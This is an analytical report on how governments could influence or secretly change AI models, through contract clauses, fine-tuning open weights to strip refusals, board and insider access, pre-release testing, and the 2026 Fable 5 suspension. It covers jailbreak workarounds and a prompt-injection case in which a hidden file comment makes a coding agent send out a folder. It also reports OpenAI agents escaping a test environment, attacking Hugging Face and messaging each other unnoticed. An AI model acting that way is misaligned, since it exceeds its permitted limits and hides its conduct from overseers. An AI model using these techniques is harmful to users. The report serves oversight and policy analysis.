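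The Information first reported the clause on safety settings. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allowed all lawful use, but Axios's article, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), cites only The Information for the duty to adjust safety settings. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request". Turner said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so he may have learned its terms inside the company, but he may also have been repeating press reports. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google reaffirmed its opposition to domestic mass surveillance but did not address the clause.

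If the reports are accurate, this is the clearest duty to change safeguards for the state in any of these contracts. Google would have agreed in advance to help, whereas OpenAI says it can refuse such a request. However, the quoted clause covers settings and filters, which are separate from the model's weights. Google could comply by configuring the classified service differently, without retraining Gemini or giving officials access to its systems. The clause does not explicitly limit the adjustments to the government's service, but the contract is for Gemini on classified networks, so it probably does not extend to the public app.

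### Retraining Meta's open weights

To retrain one of Meta's Llama models, an agency copies the files to its own servers, gathers examples of the answers it wants and fine-tunes the weights until the model produces similar answers. If the examples show compliance with requests that the original model refuses, the training can remove many of its refusals. The agency can also train a small add-on that changes the model's output and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training material can stay on a classified network.

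The agency can then alter its copy in any way, while Meta cannot change that copy and may never learn that it exists. Agencies can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so OpenAI controls its classified cloud service but not every OpenAI model an agency might use.

To affect the public, the agency would have to distribute its retrained version, for instance by uploading it to a download site under an official-looking name. A user could detect the counterfeit by comparing its checksum with that of Meta's original. This check would not reveal a change that Meta itself had put into the original release.

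| Deployment | Who runs it | Who can change it after delivery | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | The Pentagon, its contractors and cloud providers | Not Anthropic; it can only offer a replacement | Undisputed facts in a court order |
| OpenAI on classified networks | OpenAI, in the cloud | OpenAI, including its filters | OpenAI's own account, with contract excerpts |
| Gemini on classified networks | Not clear from the reported terms | Google, which must reportedly help to adjust filters on request | Press reports |
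| Llama on an agency's servers | The agency | The agency | The nature of open weights |

### Could a government change spread to the public version?

Claude Gov shows that a leading developer will build a model with different safeguards for the state. It is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter the public's model, because the company sold the variant openly to a customer that knew what it was getting, and later gave up most of its classified work rather than drop two restrictions. But building a variant does make secret changes technically easier, since a company could reuse the staff and training examples that made a model refuse less for one customer with little extra work.

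Whether a change spreads depends partly on where the developer makes it. If the public and government versions start from the same base model (the network after pre-training), fine-tuning a copy for an agency changes only that copy, unless someone builds the next public model from it or trains the public model on its answers. A change to the shared pre-training data would affect both versions. Lin's order documents that Anthropic loses all access to the government version at delivery, but does not cover how Anthropic separates the two versions in training.

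A separate variant may therefore protect the public, because the developer can satisfy the agency without changing anyone else's model. If an agency uses the same weights as the public, as the CDC apparently did, the developer can change the weights for everyone, make a separate copy or adjust the filters for that customer. The last two would usually be less risky commercially, because a change for everyone could annoy millions of users. OpenAI says that it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training, so its government and public models may be fairly close. If they are, a demand that OpenAI could meet only by retraining would leave it to choose between changing the public model and making a separate copy.

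Some changes that agencies request might reach the public models for innocent reasons. If the Pentagon wants better analysis of a foreign language or more reliable software agents, a developer has good reason to build that into the base model and sell it to everyone. Officials can make such requests through the test data and briefings that the 2025 agreements let them supply, and the wording that The Intercept quotes does not limit their influence to government variants. Better Arabic translation would worry few users, but officials could use the same meetings to encourage changes that users would like less.

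A change could also reach the public model through shared staff. OpenAI's cleared researchers may learn things from classified work that they cannot legally tell uncleared colleagues. If one of them then proposed a change to the public model, the colleagues reviewing it might not know the real reason, though they would still see the change itself. The researcher would also need access to the public model's training or filters. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether the same people work on both versions.

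The government's prompts are unlikely to change Anthropic's public models, because the company cannot see them and so cannot train on them. OpenAI's staff work much more closely with its classified service, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it can train on what users type there. Secrecy rules make it unlikely that classified text would be used to train a public model, since the model might repeat it to someone without clearance.

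A change made for the Pentagon could most directly reach the public through an update system that serves both versions. If OpenAI distributed one set of filters to all its services, such a change could reach ordinary users by accident or design. Classified networks normally have no open connection to the internet, so staff would need a controlled way to transfer updates, which would probably make it harder for changes to spread automatically. OpenAI describes a stack that it runs and updates, but this description doesn't establish how much of the system the two versions share.

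The government also has a reason to avoid weakening the models that everyone uses. The District Court found that defence contractors sell it products that contain Claude or were built with Claude's help, and agencies such as the CDC have used the commercial version directly. If Claude wrote insecure code for everyone, some of that code would end up in American government systems. If the flaw were in a base model that Claude Gov shared, the Pentagon might install the flaw on its own classified networks. This argument does not apply to a change aimed at a single foreign account, which would not affect the contractors' Claude or the Pentagon's copy.

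## What influence could a former NSA director on OpenAI's board have over its models?

A government could also try to influence a developer through someone who already works there or sits on its board. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who used to run the National Security Agency (NSA), came under this suspicion as soon as he joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. As a director, he can help delay or stop a model's release. Changing a model requires access that directors do not normally have, so any scheme to do that through him would also need an engineer.

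### From the NSA to OpenAI's board

In 2018 President Trump picked Nakasone, then leader of the Army's branch of US Cyber Command, to head both the NSA and the whole command, which carries out the military's operations in computer networks. He kept both jobs under President Biden and retired in February 2024, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). While in office he urged Congress to renew Section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. His support suggests he thinks companies should sometimes have to help intelligence agencies, at least with surveillance.

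OpenAI appointed Nakasone four months after he retired. In its announcement of 13 June, OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as the reason. The company has to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and it also expected him to advise on using AI to detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. He joined the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) had set up on 28 May. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* and praised his realism about China.

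Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, took the opposite view. The next morning he posted, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). He wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director and called the decision a betrayal of the rights of everyone on earth.

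In the passages Roytburg quotes, Snowden does not name the reason for Nakasone's appointment or explain what Nakasone would do. There is at least one other reason to appoint him. He has spent years defending networks against foreign spies, who would like to steal OpenAI's weights, though OpenAI could also have had a worse motive. Snowden's 2023 criticism of OpenAI for keeping its training data and weights from the public seems more useful here, because this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone has tampered with a model.

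Nakasone very probably still has his board seat. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed him as one of eight directors in mid-June 2026. OpenAI added two more in July and another in September, and by November the board had 11 members, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company. That total is possible only if nobody left or if OpenAI replaced someone unnoticed. The evidence for his committee seat is older and weaker. *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an Inside Philanthropy article that staff wrote with help from AI, placed him on the committee in late June.

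### What a director can do

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board, and Nakasone sat on both in June.

A director receives the board's papers and can question managers about them. Delaware law, which governs both organisations, also lets directors inspect books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role. Nakasone can therefore learn a good deal about unreleased models and weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

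His formal power to act on that knowledge is much smaller. He has one vote on each board, and a single director has no general authority to give employees orders. Even a majority's power can be limited in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days and the company replaced most of the directors.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own or anyone else's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how this duty has applied at OpenAI since the company restructured in October 2025. The Foundation's directors must serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. The company's directors may consider only that mission when they decide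 on safety and security.

A director who secretly weakened a product for an intelligence agency would have trouble defending this as a service to all of humanity, though he might sincerely believe that the world is safer when the United States knows more than its rivals. The duty is also hard to enforce against conduct that nobody discovers. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which her office takes to be "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In theory, these include a foreign ministry that uses ChatGPT, but she would have to learn that something was wrong before she could act on its behalf.

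### The committee's power to stop a release

At first the Safety and Security Committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By February 2025 it could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

The restructuring that October mostly preserved the committee's powers and made them harder to remove. The committee stayed with the Foundation, and the memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just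 cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The committee has used these powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a release on other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony but notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

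The campaign doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The committee's members serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI has not said what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, or whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

These doubts gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, although its staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about these warning signs. If it had not, staff could probably also hide a few altered training examples from it. In that case, a committee member who wanted to direct such a change would also struggle, because he would know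 little about the company's daily work.

### Why stopping a model is different from changing it

The power to stop a release does not let the committee decide how the model behaves. If it blocks a new version, the public keeps using the old one, with the same weights. Blocking a release neither requires nor provides access to the training systems.

The committee's power to require mitigation measures comes closer to letting it change a model. It could pressure the company by refusing to approve a model until the company made it decline certain requests, but engineers would have to make the change by retraining the model or adjusting its filters. Staff would know what the committee had asked for, and some would have to test the result.

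Suppose, in the invented case, that Nakasone wanted a coding model to write insecure code for the foreign ministry. He could hardly ask the committee openly to require this. He would have to present it to Kolter and the other members as a safety measure, then rely on managers and engineers not to ask why it made the code less safe. A harmful change would be easier to arrange without involving the committee.

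An agency might gain more from delaying a release. If a new model were very good at finding flaws in software, the NSA might want a few extra weeks to repair American systems or to use flaws it already knew about in foreign ones. The former NSA director could argue for that delay on ordinary safety grounds, and might well believe the argument. He could also argue for stricter refusals of hacking requests. Public models would then change in a way that suited the NSA, but the change would affect everyone and the reasons would at least sound legitimate. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether he was doing his old employer a favour or giving the security advice OpenAI hired him to give.

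### Does the suspicion hold up?

The case against Nakasone holds only if he still has loyalties and contacts in the intelligence world, learns things at OpenAI that the NSA would want, and can either protect someone who has already acted or get someone to act.

Paul Nakasone almost certainly has contacts in government. After he left it, he became the founding director of an institute for national defence at Vanderbilt University, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), and that job would be difficult to do without them. His loyalty is harder to judge. A general may feel loyal to his country or his old colleagues without being willing to take instructions from the present administration. Former officials can also be on poor terms with the government they served. Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary who joined OpenAI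 in November 2026, had resigned earlier that year after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

Nakasone also very likely learns things that would interest the NSA, such as what an unreleased model can do in a cyberattack. But the government can learn much of this without him, from the briefings that OpenAI agreed to give the Pentagon in 2025. A secret source would be most useful for information that the company prefers not to share, especially weaknesses in its security. An agency that knew these weaknesses could break into OpenAI's systems more easily and might then change a model without any help from inside. Revealing them seems the most dangerous thing a disloyal director could do, and it would require only a conversation. Passing on such information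 would breach Nakasone's duty to OpenAI, and no public evidence suggests that he has done so.

It would be riskier for Nakasone to ask an employee for a favour. An engineer might hesitate to refuse a famous general on the board, but would also remember a strange request from a director and could report it. The NSA could instead recruit the engineer directly without telling Nakasone, which would be safer for the agency because colleagues and journalists would suspect him first.

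He might be more useful for protecting someone who had altered a model. If OpenAI's security staff reported an unexplained change to the committee, he could argue that it was harmless or that the investigation should stay small. His experience would give his opinion weight, perhaps more than it deserved on a question about model training. However, Kolter specialises in the safety of machine learning and could challenge a technical excuse. An investigation might also continue without the committee.

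A director who knows government secrets creates a problem even if he is honest. Suppose Nakasone knew from his time in government that the NSA had found a way into a system OpenAI relies on. He ought to warn the company as a director, but revealing classified information could be a crime, even after he has retired or given up his security clearance. He could press for a general security review without giving the reason, withdraw from the discussion, or resign. The other directors would see only that he had become unusually interested in one supplier or had withdrawn.

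The same secrecy would make an innocent explanation impossible to check. If Nakasone voted against a repair that colleagues thought necessary, he might have a good reason he could not share, or he might be protecting an agency's access. The board can reduce this risk by requiring him to recuse himself from decisions that involve his former employer. OpenAI's present Pentagon deal reportedly excludes the NSA, so a new agreement with the agency would be an obvious time to adopt such a rule.

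### People with closer ties to the government

Nakasone left government in 2024, but Paul Christiano, a newer member of the same committee, still works for it. Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September 2026, is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, so he knows much better than Nakasone how someone might alter a model's behaviour. That expertise does not give him permission to retrain a model, and he sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

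The Foundation announced that Christiano, in his government role, would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This should stop him from testing the models of a company he helps govern. The announcement includes no similar commitment for his OpenAI role, such as staying out of committee decisions on what the company gives to CAISI. A good recusal rule should not depend on a director's character, even though Christiano's long public record of concern about AI safety makes him unlikely to help weaken a model.

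Other people with government ties work at OpenAI below the board. Driscoll, its senior counselor for national security modernisation, advises senior leaders and helps staff understand what security institutions need. He could therefore pass on an agency's wishes and recommend that OpenAI meet them, but his published duties do not include changing models.

Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government business, is a colonel and intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board*, and previously oversaw Project Maven at the Pentagon. Unlike a retired general, he has military superiors who can give him lawful orders while he is on duty, but those orders would not extend to his civilian job at OpenAI. His position still matters because he deals with the agencies that might want a different model and works for the company that could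 build it. He would normally have to pass any such request to the people who run or train the models.

The engineers with security clearances whom OpenAI places with the military are even closer to the software. They may hear an agency's requests directly and be able to configure the service it uses. Whether they could also change public ChatGPT depends on which systems they can access, which OpenAI has not published.

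| Post | Power over the model | What a secret change to the public version would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Director on the Safety and Security Committee | Can vote to delay a release or require mitigation measures | Someone to make the change, and a way to hide its purpose from colleagues |
| Senior adviser | Can recommend changes | Managers who agree and engineers who act |
| Head of government business | Can pass on an agency's requests | Engineers with access to the public systems |
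| Engineer placed with an agency | May be able to configure the agency's service | Access to the public systems |
| Engineer who trains or runs public models | Can change training data, weights, instructions or filters, within set permissions | A way past reviewers and logs |

An intelligence service that wanted to alter a model would therefore do better to recruit an engineer than a board member. The engineer would not need a security clearance or any public link to the government, and might be fairly junior. In May 2025, one person's edit to Grok's instructions changed what its users saw, at least briefly. Changing a large model's weights would usually be harder, because it takes more computing power and more people handle the result before release.

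A director could best help such an engineer by influencing the company's controls. The committee reviews security practices, so it can ask how many people must approve a change to the weights and who reads the logs afterwards. A disloyal member could argue over months for looser rules, perhaps by claiming that approvals were slowing urgent security fixes. He would have to argue this in front of colleagues, and it would go against the reason OpenAI gave for appointing him. If Nakasone instead does the job OpenAI described and tightens those controls, he will make it harder for anyone, including the NSA, to tamper with the models.

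## What does government testing before release let officials see, demand or change?

The NSA can learn about unreleased models through government testing, without having a former director on a company's board. Developers have let government testers examine new models before release since 2024, and an executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a leading role. The testers can see a lot and can ask for changes, but no public evidence suggests that they can alter a model themselves. Other officials can act on security findings. In June 2026, one finding led the Commerce Department to issue an order that made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all users for more than two weeks.

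### Who has agreed to testing

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST, the institute's parent agency, described the agreements as the first of their kind in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, so a company could presumably have withdrawn without breaking the law.

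The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The renegotiated agreements reflect directives from the Commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but the announcement does not identify the terms that changed.

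Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI has far less staff and computing power than the companies it tests. CAISI also answers to political appointees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Chris Fall had recently become director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job within four days.

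It is not publicly known whether Meta has given the government a model to test. CAISI has announced no agreement with the company, and in June 2026 the government was reportedly still urging it to share its models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta attended a meeting with officials about the new testing scheme, after which the White House announced no agreements. The AI Now Institute lists Meta among the companies taking part in the process. The scheme would not cover Meta's open-weight releases, because the White House excluded open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

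### What the testers get

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack program if it refuses to, so they need a version that will try. During the test, they may therefore have a more capable hacking tool than the public will get.

Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The NSA has been a member since the taskforce was created in 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where an agency can test a model on attack methods it would not want to show the developer.

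The NIST announcement does not specify whether testers send requests to the developer's servers or hold a copy of the weights. If they use the developer's servers, its staff may be able to see the tests. If they hold a copy on a classified network, the developer probably cannot see the tests, and the testers could retrain the copy. Retraining it would not change the model the public uses, since the developer releases its own version.

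Testers also learn how the safeguards work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised that its technical staff would work beside the evaluators and that it would contribute a "significant" amount of computing power. This help partly addresses Ji's concern about resources, but it also makes the testers more dependent on the company they are testing.

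### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 put much of this testing on a new footing. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at cyber operations.
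2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A rejected draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

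Under section 3(c) of the order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, so a developer can decline to hand over a model. However, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer cannot decline the assessment. The NSA can use a classified standard to label a model as covered, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The label alone does not change a model, but officials can use it to identify which companies to contact.

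The order also partly settled a dispute within the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. The order gives the NSA the decisive judgement and makes Commerce one of several departments to consult. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

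CAISI seems to have lost some of its public role. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told it days after the order to stop publishing the results of its model tests. Senator Ted Budd asked about the reported instruction in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI still works on testing. It became CAISSI in the autumn, when the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and then joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov.

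### A framework that only the companies can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official announced that it was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through it with the companies the next day. Three people familiar with those discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the same.

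CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since. The framework may contain sensible limits on what officials can ask for, but a foreign customer cannot know.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of cyber tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts this but argues that officials could publish the thresholds, deadlines and outcomes while keeping the tests secret. The government has long published the limits that apply to exporters of encryption and computer hardware. She also wants developers to have a way to appeal, and a rule that a model may be released if the review misses its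 deadline.

De Mooy suspects that labs comply because resisting would be worse for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best example. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to vetted partners, and De Mooy describes a restricted rollout that lasted two weeks. Officials thus affected who could use the model and when, but neither account reports that they asked for changes to its behavior. The Next Web calls the scheme a "de facto gating mechanism", which seems a fair description of the timing, though a company can still lawfully ignore the request.

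### The accord and the bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors supervise this work.

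The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It gives officials no new access to models. If the companies keep their promises, it could make a secret change somewhat harder, because an outside auditor checking the controls on training might notice an engineer who bypassed them. An auditor would be less useful against a change management had approved, unless the auditor also examined what approved changes did.

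Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on the AI industry and report its advice within 120 days. Two of its four leaders come from agencies that use the industry's models for intelligence and war. Jay Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

A bill in Congress would go much further than the order or the accord. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological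 or radiological dangers, and could take 30 more.

The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. The recommendations would therefore be close to orders from an intelligence agency to modify the public model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials could not block it forever by doing nothing.

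Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, since nobody can test for a secret attack method without knowing it. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and users would have to trust it to keep that work separate from its testing. If it recommended that a coding model refuse to look for a certain kind of software flaw, it might fear that criminals would use the flaw, or it might be using the flaw itself. Outsiders could not tell which if the recommendation were classified.

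The House has sent the bill to committee. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will probably need to reintroduce it.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What officials get | Power over the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | Early versions, often with fewer safeguards | Can report flaws and suggest fixes |
| June 2026 order | No, though the NSA can label a model without consent | Up to 30 days with a covered model | None in law; influence over timing in practice |
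| White House accord | No | No new access | None |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | The model, plus training and testing information | Release would generally depend on NSA recommendations |

### Changes that followed a government test

Developers have changed products because government testers found flaws in them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

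In the same month, Anthropic described work with CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had found ways to get harmful requests past Anthropic's filters, such as disguising them with ciphers. Anthropic improved the filters and restructured part of its safeguards.

Both accounts are useful evidence of how the process works when it goes well, though they come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative. In each case, the testers found and described a flaw, and the company's engineers decided how to fix it and made the change. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements". The changes reached ordinary users, including those abroad, and appear to have made the products safer.

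A repair of this kind would also be a good way to hide a harmful change. An engineer told by the government that a filter misses certain requests has no obvious reason to be suspicious, and may adopt whatever fix it proposes. But a filter that blocks more requests cannot easily be used to plant insecure code in a customer's software. To do that, a tester would have to persuade the company to retrain the model on chosen examples, which would be a much stranger request.

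### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cyber work, but has much stronger safeguards. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

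On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Officials therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic chose to apply it to all users.

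The finding behind it came from researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no such abilities, and that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. A coalition of cybersecurity experts made a similar argument, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government has not published evidence that would settle this.

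It has also not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but had never used one so broadly. Just Security also notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

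Section 3(c) of the June order stops officials from treating the order as a licensing power, but Section 5 leaves every other legal authority in place. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used one of those authorities, export law, to impose what amounted to a licence requirement on two models. It applied the law to the models themselves rather than to the chips that run them.

### What Anthropic changed to get Fable 5 back

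Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

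Fable 5 came back with a different safeguard. Anthropic said that, "working closely with the government", it had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company claims that the classifier stops the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security work.

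CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not given its own account in public. If Anthropic is right, government specialists thought well of the safeguards that another part of the Commerce Department had treated as grounds for an emergency order.

Anthropic does not describe the new classifier as a condition for lifting the controls, but it seems very likely that government pressure influenced the change. The order had taken away Anthropic's best public product, and the company wanted to satisfy the officials who could restore it. This is the clearest known case of legal pressure from the US government leading a developer to change a model available worldwide. It fits the idea of a compelled modification fairly well, although Anthropic changed a filter around the model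 and does not report retraining the weights.

Anthropic publicly announced the order the same day and later explained the new filter, including its drawbacks for users. A letter about a narrower change might have stayed private, because Commerce does not publish such letters and the change would have been less obvious to users than a missing model. The company would have had to decide whether to tell them.

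### How much power testing gives the state

Testing can put pressure on a developer, mostly through delay. A company that has booked computing power and promised a model to customers can lose a great deal if its release slips by a few weeks while rivals keep selling. The Fable 5 order added to this pressure, since every developer now knows that an unfavourable finding might lead to a shutdown. Developers can also object publicly, as Anthropic did when it called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants that power to rest on a transparent process set out in law.

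No public document gives government testers the access needed to change a model. They examine it and report their findings, and the developer's staff make any changes. Testers given a version without safeguards can get more answers from it, but they still can't alter the copy the public will use. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA more say over the result, but judging by MeriTalk's description, the developer's engineers would still make the changes.

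A change made after a CAISI test reaches more users than a change to a government variant such as Claude Gov, because CAISI tests the model that is about to be released to the public, partly so that the developer can fix it. If the developer followed a bad recommendation, a foreign ministry using the model would receive the resulting change in the next ordinary update.

It is harder to judge whether a requested change could stay secret. Officials can hide from users what they test, what standards they apply and what changes they request. They can't hide a change from the engineers who make it, and other testers may examine the same model. Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms examine Fable 5. All of them might miss a flaw added at the US government's request, particularly if it needed a rare trigger, but neither the company nor the agency could count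 on that.

### Flaws that testers keep to themselves

A tester could also exploit a model without asking anyone to change it. Suppose an NSA evaluator discovers that a hidden comment in a file makes a coding agent send the rest of the folder to an outside address. The NSA could tell the developer, who could then fix the agent, or it could keep the flaw secret, send a foreign ministry a document containing the comment, and wait for someone to open it with the agent.

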